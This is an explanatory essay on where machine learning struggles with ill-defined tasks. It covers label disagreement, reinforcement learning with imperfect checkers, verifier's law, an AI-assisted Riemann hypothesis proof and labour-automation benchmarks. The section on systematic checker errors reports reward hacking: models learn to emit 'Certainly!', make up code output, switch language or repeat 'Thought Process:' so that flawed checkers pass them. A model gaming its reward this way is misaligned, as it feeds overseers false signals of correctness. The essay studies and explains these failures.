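# Where machine learning fails outside well-defined problems: missing, changing, context-dependent and disputed information

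## What makes a problem well defined?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Machine translation, speech recognition and chatbots such as ChatGPT all rely on it. Learned systems do best on well-defined tasks, which have a stated goal, sufficient information, explicit limits and an agreed way to tell success from failure. They tend to do worse when fewer of these conditions are met. People were arguing about what makes a problem well defined decades before there were language models, and those arguments still hold up.

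### Learning from examples

To build a program that sorts customers' complaints about banks, a developer collects complaints and gives each one a label, the answer the program should give, such as "mortgage" or "student loan". The labels often come from annotators, people paid to read each complaint and pick a category. The model is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the text of a complaint and outputs a probability for each category.

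At the start the weights are random and the probabilities are worthless. Training compares each output with the label and computes a loss, a number for how bad the answer was. For sorting tasks the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A model that gave the correct label 90% has a loss of about 0.11 on that complaint; one that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.3. Averaged over n complaints, the loss is

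L(w) = −(1/n) · Σ log p_w(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where w stands for the weights, xᵢ for a complaint and yᵢ for its label. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss. It moves each weight a little that way and repeats, many thousands of times.

That formula contains only complaints, labels and weights. It has no term for the purpose of the sorting, for complaints that nobody collected, or for whether the annotator was right. The model therefore learns what annotators do. If two thirds of annotators file a certain sort of complaint under "debt collection", the loss is lowest when the model gives "debt collection" a probability of two thirds.

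Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of labels. The model makes attempts, something scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, only how to recognise a good one, so a model can find solutions that no person ever showed it. However, the score now stands in for the goal, so training cannot account for anything the score doesn't measure.

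Language models go through both kinds of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect and filter a huge body of text. They then pretrain the model, which is the same fitting to examples as before, except that the label is the next fragment of text. Because the labels come from the text itself, no annotator has to write them, and the examples can run into the trillions. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise puts pretraining first and describes it as often the stage that needs the most computing and data. It also cites evidence that the choice of text greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave.

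Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, which uses a score for the model's outputs. The score can come from a second model (the reward model), which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs to predict which output they would prefer. For mathematics and code, it can come from an automatic check such as a test suite.

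Predicting the next word of an existing document is about as well defined as a task can be. Helping somebody write a difficult letter to a landlord is much less well defined, and the later stages of training exist to take a model from the first task to the second.

### Simon on structure

The standard account of the difference comes from Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought a formal definition impossible and offered a list of requirements instead. A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of these:

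1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one "problem space" can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that a solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. The space can also represent the moves between states, including illegal moves that a solver might think about.
4. It can represent any knowledge the solver might acquire about the problem.
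5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the space reflects the relevant laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The first requirement bears most directly on machine learning, because a loss or a reward just is a mechanical way of scoring an answer.

Simon then showed that hardly any problem meets all the requirements. A proof checker can settle whether a proof in formal logic is valid, but finding the proof fails requirement four, because a good theorem prover may borrow an analogy from another proof or reason about the logic from outside it, and nobody listed those resources in advance. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but no machine can search the whole game, so a chess program picks the move that maximises an approximate evaluation of the board. That evaluation is a proxy, a measurable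 quantity used in place of the thing that matters, and a program can maximise it and still lose. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game.

Simon put the design of a house at the ill-defined end of the range. An architect who isn't copying a standard plan begins with no test of a good answer and no bounded set of options. Simon's list of possible building materials includes ice and camel hides. The architect defines the problem while working on it. When considering heating, for example, the architect recalls that the house should be kept at 70 degrees and that the coldest expected night is −5, and designing the heating system is then close to ordinary engineering. The risk is that the architect may solve a later subproblem in a way that undoes an earlier solution without noticing.

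Simon argued that the boundary is vague and that problems become well structured only as somebody prepares them for a solver. He concluded, optimistically, that AI would need no fundamentally new ideas to handle ill-structured problems. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) starts from the same view but is much more pessimistic. It argues that every success of AI came on a well-structured problem, and that people had done the structuring, which was the hard part. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had already answered a version of this objection. They argued that if all the difficulty lay in setting a problem up, only the first puzzle of a given type would be a problem at all. Their answer seems right, but it shows only that solving is some of the work, and Simon granted that much of the effort goes into structuring. Experiments are needed to find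 out how much of that effort a machine can take over.

*Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on tools for visual analysis, points out that well-structured problems, those with clear starting points and goals, can still be very hard. Mathematicians may take a century to prove a theorem, even though the test for a correct proof is clear throughout.

### Two kinds of wickedness

Also in 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems that are hard to structure in this way "wicked", and listed ten properties that distinguish them from "tame" ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, restates several of these properties in machine learning terms. There is no well-defined set of candidate solutions to search. Each case may have features that override its similarity to earlier cases, which creates difficulties for any method that learns from them. People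 find out what the problem is only by trying to act on it. The paper treats wickedness as a matter of degree, as Simon did with structure.

Simon's requirements, by contrast, are relative to the solver, so a bigger memory and a faster processor make some problems better structured. But more computing power does little to settle whether a city should build a motorway when residents disagree about what would count as a solution. Even without a dispute, a problem may have no correct answer. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) classifies design problems as ill-structured because their solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong.

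The psychologist Robin Hogarth later used "wicked" in a different sense, to describe the conditions under which a person learns. Feedback is plentiful and accurate in a kind environment, but poor, misleading or absent in a wicked one. Hogarth's favourite example was a New York physician of the early twentieth century who diagnosed typhoid, before other symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. The diagnoses always proved right because the physician was carrying the infection from one tongue to the next on unwashed hands.

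*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) turned this into a comparison between the setting where someone learns and the setting where they apply the lesson. Its running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to pick recruits. In one version, the manager sees job performance only for applicants who scored above 10, because the firm rejected the rest. In another, the local university lowers its admission standards, and the strongest candidates disappear from the applicant pool without the manager knowing. In a third, the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test for their performance. In each version, the manager's experience looks like solid evidence, but more of it may not help because the mismatch between the settings is systematic.

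The same argument applies to a model in the manager's place. The training data are the learning setting, and machine learning researchers call a difference between those data and the data the model is used on "distribution shift". Two refinements from Hogarth and colleagues also apply. A kind environment can be hard to predict if it contains a lot of noise, and a changing environment can be kind when the change follows a pattern already visible in the record, as the seasons do.

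Wicked environments mislead people as well as machines. Kahneman and Klein, psychologists who had expected to disagree, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment offers valid cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. Firefighters and neonatal nurses often meet both conditions. Stock pickers don't, and neither did the political experts in Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasting, who made long-range predictions no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Confidence is little help in judging whether to trust an intuition, since a wrong one feels the same as a right one.

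A poor record for machines in some setting is also not, by itself, a reason to hand the decision back to a person. Kahneman and Klein describe Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies. In almost all of them, simple statistical formulas predicted more accurately than human judges, most of whom were clinical psychologists. Lewis Goldberg later fitted a separate formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, then tested the clinicians and their formulas on new patients. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated because it always gave the same answer to the same evidence.

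### Two meanings of "unstructured"

The word "unstructured" causes confusion here. In computing, it usually describes data without a fixed format, such as emails, photographs and recordings, as opposed to a table with named columns. Deep learning, which passes data through many layers of adjustable connections, works well on such data, unlike earlier hand-written programs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that early layers in an image model may detect edges while deeper ones combine them into faces or objects, without anyone programming those features by hand.

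The other meaning, Simon's, concerns the problem. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a current version, in which a task is ill defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are under-specified or open to interpretation. A task can easily have unstructured data without being ill defined, or the reverse. Deciding whether a photograph shows a cat is a well-defined task with unstructured data, while deciding which of five hospitals deserves more money may have no agreed test of success even when the data is in a clean spreadsheet. Progress in handling unstructured data is therefore not evidence of progress on ill-defined tasks.

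### Sorting complaints

In its easiest form, the complaint-sorting job has a fixed list of categories. Every complaint contains what a reader needs to categorize it, next year's complaints resemble this year's, everybody knows what the sorting is for, and any two careful readers would choose the same category. The developer can test a model by holding back some labelled complaints and counting the model's errors on them.

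Real complaints are messier. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired ten people to sort 3,000 complaints from a US government database into six categories. They paid four cents a complaint and let annotators enter 0 if unsure. The annotators' average accuracy, measured against the category on file, was 78.6%, and they left 7.9% unlabelled. All ten matched the file on 671 complaints, and none did on 36.

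First, *information can be missing*. The annotators' most common error was filing complaints about prepaid and debit cards under bank accounts. In one such complaint, a customer writes at length about Capital One holding back funds and mentions owning "the Card" only towards the end. A bank clerk would look up the account, but a model that has only the text can't. Other complaints never arrive because the customer gave up or didn't know where to write, so the model can't learn from them, just as Hogarth's manager couldn't learn from the rejected applicants.

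Now suppose *the world changes* and the bank starts offering instalment loans at online checkouts. Complaints about these loans fit none of the six categories, but the model's six probabilities still have to add up to one, so it assigns each complaint to one of the categories, possibly with a high probability. No error message appears, and accuracy on last year's held-back complaints is unchanged.

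*Unstated context* is harder to spot. One borrower in the database, who was behind on a car loan, describes a lender who kept phoning the borrower's workplace after being asked to stop, until the employer issued a final written warning. The database lists this complaint under vehicle loans. Of the ten annotators, three agreed, three chose debt collection, one chose student loan and three entered 0. A regulator counting complaints by product would want "vehicle loan", while a lawyer looking for abusive collection calls would want "debt collection". Annotators were told to choose the most appropriate category given the complaint's topic, which doesn't settle which of the two is right.

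Last, *people may disagree about the answer* even when they know the purpose, though this is easy to overestimate. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed written definitions of each category cut disagreement among the language models that applied them by a factor of up to 57. Most of the remaining disagreement came from ambiguous cases where more than one provision applied. So a fair amount of apparent disagreement comes from missing context, which a longer document can supply. But models that follow the same document will agree with one another even if the document is wrong, and where people dispute what it should say, whoever writes it decides which side's answer the models give.

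The recorded label can be doubtful too. In a set of news stories that Totakura and colleagues also used, an item about currency traders turning against the dollar is labeled "World". Nine of ten annotators chose "Business", which seems reasonable.

Three of the ten people who read the car-loan complaint entered 0, meaning they thought the right response was to decline to answer. Totakura and colleagues discarded examples where the annotator had entered 0, which leaves seven labels for this complaint. A model trained on them would have the lowest loss if, for complaints like this one, it predicted about 43% for vehicle loan, 43% for debt collection and 14% for student loan. It couldn't learn that some readers would decline to answer, because none of its six outputs represents that response.

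## Why do learned systems do so well when success can be checked?

The complaint sorter could at best reproduce its annotators' decisions. A model trained by reinforcement learning does not have this limit. For programs, sums and formal proofs, an automatic check can supply the score, and the training is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

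### One round of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the method as a loop of four steps. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. The checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The most common version, group relative policy optimization, expresses the comparison as a number called the advantage:

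Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. (This uses the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when working out the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives slightly smaller advantages.)

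Successes get a larger advantage when they are rare. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. If seven pass, each gets +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65.

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of the method on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time, and a model that never solves it gets no signal from it however long the training runs. Rad and colleagues also conclude from their equations that training can amplify correct solutions only if the model already produces them occasionally. But their equations treat each problem separately. In a real model, all problems share the same weights, so practice on easier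 problems can raise the chance of a first success on a harder one.

### Unreliable checks

Now suppose the checker passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In a group with two right answers and six wrong ones, on average 1.6 of the right answers pass and so do 1.8 of the wrong ones. More than half of the rewarded attempts are wrong, which sounds fatal. But a right answer still earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one only 0.3, so the average update still favours right answers. The gap between the two is

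J = P(pass | right) − P(pass | wrong) = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5

compared with 1 for a perfect checker. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the sign of J decides where training ends up. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, only more slowly than with a perfect check. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. When they trained a small language model to write Python with deliberately corrupted scores, its accuracy on new problems rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

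This result depends on the errors being random, meaning that among correct answers, and among incorrect ones, only chance determines which the checker misjudges. More attempts average such errors out. To test how much random error training can tolerate, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on simple programming problems. Each group of attempts had a fixed probability of having all its test results inverted. An inversion reverses the sign of each advantage A, so at a 30% rate the average update is 0.7A − 0.3A, or 40% of the clean one. The final score was within 1 point of clean training at rates up to 20% and about 2 points lower at 30%, although with so few runs the true losses could be larger. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

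Such tolerance isn't universal. In the same experiments, inverting the results of individual attempts did more damage than inverting those of whole groups, even at a rate of 10%. Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model, collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors a model can learn

A systematic error depends on something in the answer, such as its wording or format. More attempts don't average it out, and they give the model more chances to find it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one version, the checker passed every correct answer but also any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then did mostly correct arithmetic.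 Its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an error-free checker. Once nearly every attempt passed, the advantages shrank towards zero and the model stopped learning.

When the magic word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model began writing Python code to do the sum, but it couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one attempt gave about −33. Attempts containing "python" always passed, so training reinforced writing code and making up its output, and the model lost its earlier ability to do the arithmetic.

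Wrongly rejecting good answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because the model can often find another way to pass. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. The checker's overall error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues saw total collapse from checkers that accepted very few wrong answers at the beginning, because the harm depends on whether the model comes across the flaw often enough for training to reinforce it.

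Checkers in actual use both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. Software tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from a well-known collection of real bugs, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests. Judge models, which are language models that grade another model's output, can also accept wrong answers. One judge wrongly rewarded phrases that introduce reasoning, and after another model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

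A developer watching the scores would not see that a checker was accepting wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains why. If a checker accepts two different answers to a question and one is wrong, the training record, with every attempt and verdict, would be identical whichever answer was wrong. No analysis of that record alone can therefore guarantee finding the error. An audit, which is a separate and trustworthy check of some of the accepted answers, can help. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other knowledge of what is correct. A developer who knows arithmetic and reads a model's sums is already auditing, but this gets harder as the answers become too difficult for the developer to judge.

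These findings all come from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few of the models were large. Researchers in this area have mostly not tested whether the largest models find loopholes more readily. They might, since a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the success of checkable training into a general forecast in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve, as anyone who has done a sudoku knows. Others are about equally hard, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and for some the check is harder: anybody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional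 to how checkable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Checkability has five parts:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked by degree, instead of only passing or failing.

People can sometimes create these conditions. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, but somebody has to work out the answers first.

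Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered a shorter list in November 2025. The environment must be resettable, so a new attempt can start from scratch; efficient, so many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. Wei's list is mostly about the check, and Karpathy's adds how far an AI can practise the task. A school may have an excellent test of whether pupils read better after a year of a new teaching method, but each attempt takes a year and the school cannot teach the same pupils again from the beginning.

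Wei's evidence that these lists predict where progress came is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also says, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so the record contains few cases where the law could have failed. The law is also hard to disprove, because a checkable problem that stays unsolved may just need more time.

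Benchmark gains can also mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why. One explanation is that the test was in the model's training data. When given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for more than half of them, while a Llama model could do so for under 4%. The random rewards had little effect on other model families.

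Open problems make a better test, since a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found.

### The mathematics of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, implies tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check each step.

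The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof itself. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert export of the proof, in case the code contained something malicious. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker processed the full export in under 28 minutes. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years, which makes this an extreme case of Wei's asymmetry.

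Proving the Riemann hypothesis fits Wei's list less neatly than one might expect. Checking the proof takes half an hour rather than seconds, although Lean can check its 175,187 files piece by piece. More importantly, a proof of the whole hypothesis is either valid or not. A model that practised only on the Riemann hypothesis would have failed every attempt, and every advantage would have been zero. The skill must therefore have come from elsewhere, presumably from reading mathematics and practising on problems that the model could sometimes solve. By contrast, one of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Each attempt gets a size, and a slightly smaller hexagon counts as progress. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like that directly, by repeatedly guessing and measuring the result.

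The law also does not easily explain differences within mathematics. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* what the successes had in common. He observed that nearly all of the most famous ones were examples or counterexamples, single objects with a surprising property, rather than proofs that something holds in every case (Gowers, 2026). Lean can check proofs of either kind, so ease of checking alone does not explain the pattern.

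Gowers doubted that models have a special ability to find counterexamples. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they can make many failed attempts, which suits problems best solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. Some ways of finding an example fit this description, such as going through familiar objects or picking one at random. Others require a sense of whether an approach is making progress, which Gowers called a "nose", and the models seemed weaker at these. In his conversations with ChatGPT, the model often failed to answer a question but reported having reduced it to a narrower one, which was exciting until it had happened five times with no obvious progress.

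One possible reason is that training teaches models little about which directions to abandon. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, and a reward for the final answer is the same whether an attempt succeeds directly or after fifty dead ends. Gowers suggested penalising dead ends during training to see whether models would then solve different problems.

Three months later, the Riemann proof established a claim about infinitely many cases, at a level of difficulty that Gowers had seen models reach mainly with counterexamples. This hardly refutes Gowers, who had expected rapid improvement, but the August pattern no longer marks a limit on what models can prove. It is harder to tell whether Claude found the argument through something like an intuition for which approaches would work or through a huge amount of trial and error. The proof's 17 million lines might suggest trial and error, but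 a version with 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and a proof's length is weak evidence of how it was found.

Two other explanations for the progress compete with checkability, or at least work alongside it. One is the enormous written record of mathematics. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, says a key ingredient is that the models have absorbed all past work in the field, which no person could do. In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) still found them mostly reusing techniques from the literature. The other explanation is commercial. Karpathy says, in remarks reported in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, that a model's abilities also depend on what its makers happen to put into training, and gives the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as an example. On this later view, checkability mainly sets the order in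 which tasks are automated. That seems more defensible than Wei's proportionality, because checks make a kind of training possible but somebody still has to decide to do it.

### What people supplied

People chose OpenAI's ten problems, and in each the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that the company put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. By choosing these problems, people did much of what Simon called structuring, because a famous conjecture already has an agreed statement, a literature and decades of evidence that it is worth solving.

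People often pointed to the useful literature too. Goldberg reports that by September models could solve some difficult problems after a single request of the form "Solve problem X, perhaps building on Y and Z", along with instructions to keep trying and to produce a Lean certificate. Choosing Y and Z takes expertise, though the "perhaps" suggests that the models could sometimes do without it. That month, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a result on solutions to the equations of fluid flow that become infinite in finite time. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, points out that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right analogue of that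 setting. After that, by Alpöge's account, Claude pulled far ahead.

People also had to write the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement in Lean. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added this statement to Mathlib, well before there was a proof to compare it with, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. A proof checker can't do this work, because it only establishes that a proof proves the formal statement. If the statement doesn't mean what people think it means, a correct proof settles the wrong question. Formal statements do sometimes have errors like this. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

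The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) argues in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that mathematics was always going to suit machines because it consists of applying formal rules step by step, whereas the rest of science depends on experiments in a messy physical world. His point about experiments is fair and matches Karpathy's conditions, since an experiment can be slow and hard to repeat. But his description of mathematics fits checking a proof much better than finding one, which, as Simon noted, may take a borrowed analogy.

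Frank also quotes an open letter by leading mathematicians, who call solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. If they are right, even Lean is checking a proxy. Lean took a day to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but understanding the argument is taking longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

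## How well do AI systems do loosely defined work today?

A computer can check a formal proof, but no program can reliably predict whether a client will accept an advertisement. To measure how well AI does loosely defined work, researchers therefore need real jobs and people to judge the results, which is slow and expensive.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI released a test of this kind, the *Remote Labor Index*, in October 2025. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 on average. After filtering these and adding a few projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a written brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours,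 and some took over 100. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement that builds trust in a tree-care company. Another is for a new version of a client's engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one.

An agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, gets the brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare this with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's version is at least as good as the professional's.

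Mazeika and colleagues first graded each project with a rubric, a list of criteria for an open-ended answer. They found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design, so they switched to a single overall judgement with a written justification. In Simon's terms, the evaluators have a criterion but no mechanical way to apply it.

The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but nearly all the agents' work was failing. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject almost everything. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on close cases, which are presumably more common now.

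A person probably wouldn't score 100% either. The freelancers chose which past work to sell and probably didn't pick their worst, and a second freelancer given the same brief wouldn't always do as well as the first.

When the test came out, the best agent was a commercial product called Manus. It scored 2.5%, while GPT-5 scored 1.7%, according to the United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. The best score has since risen quickly:

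| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports, such as Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), gave 16.1%. The difference seems to be due to US export controls, which interrupted the testing after 218 projects, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026). The November figure is from Anthropic's own comparisons, which Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports along with scores of about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

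The score doubled four times in about 13 months. That pace can't continue, as Hinchcliffe notes, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would exceed 100%. AI systems are still much worse at this work than at work a computer can check. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Yet the same underlying model fell short of the freelancer on 141 of the 240 projects.

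Part of the rise comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it cost more to run.

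Better conditions probably don't explain most of the rise, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first agents but scored only about 4%. In July, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored 6.3% and 8.3% with equal budgets, so the choice of model matters even when conditions are similar.

### Why the projects are hard

Agents may score low on the Remote Labor Index for reasons other than how loosely the projects are defined. Evaluators must be able to see or hear the results, so the projects tend to involve images, video, sound and 3D models. Brand and Burnham note that AI is generally weaker at these than at text. An agent that designs a ring also has to operate design software, often by taking a screenshot, clicking and taking another screenshot. Agents have been getting better at this, which may account for some of the rise in scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model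 scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

How vaguely a task is defined doesn't reliably predict whether models will fail at it. The Center for AI Safety lists music transcription among the tasks that were still out of reach in July, although a transcription can be checked note by note. Its examples of work that models finish in minutes include digital art, for which nobody could write down a complete test of success. The length of the job doesn't predict failure either. Models do about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones, or slightly better, whereas in coding, longer tasks tend to be harder for them.

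In one July project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover these flaws, because the picture doesn't show them.

The center tried to replace its human evaluators with a judge model that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. It adjusted the judge's threshold to pass about 3% of older models' work, as the human evaluators had. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them, but its absolute scores were far too high.

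The center's explanation is that judging takes the same computer skills that agents lack. A second reason may be that newer models have improved faster at making work look professional than at meeting professional standards. A threshold set on older work would then be too lenient. Hogarth's personnel manager made a similar mistake when the pool of applicants changed.

### Office work

Results on text-based work are very different. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and the average task takes a professional seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a possible client. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators compiles a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare the AI's work with a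 professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score as of February 2026, winning 60% of comparisons with professional work and tying another 14%. The best score on the Remote Labor Index that month was about 4%. Both tests rely on a person to compare AI work with professional work and have no automatic check of success, so the lack of such a check can't explain the difference. The format and length of the work are likelier reasons. The higher score is some evidence against the view that AI does well only where success is easy to check. A quote or an investigator's report has no single right answer, yet experts judged the model's version at least as good in about three-quarters of comparisons.

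APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, tests AI agents on 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that take a person about two hours on average. The agent has to find what it needs among irrelevant files, including duplicates and files from abandoned projects. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, and the same folders also hold another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. A judge model checks the answer against a rubric of mostly factual points.

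The top score in February was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The clutter is only one possible reason for the gap between this and GDPval's 74%. Mercor's contributors revised the tasks to make them harder for language models, and Brand and Burnham suspect that the test's awkward set of 79 tools held the agents back. Both February scores also predate every model behind the later jump on the Remote Labor Index.

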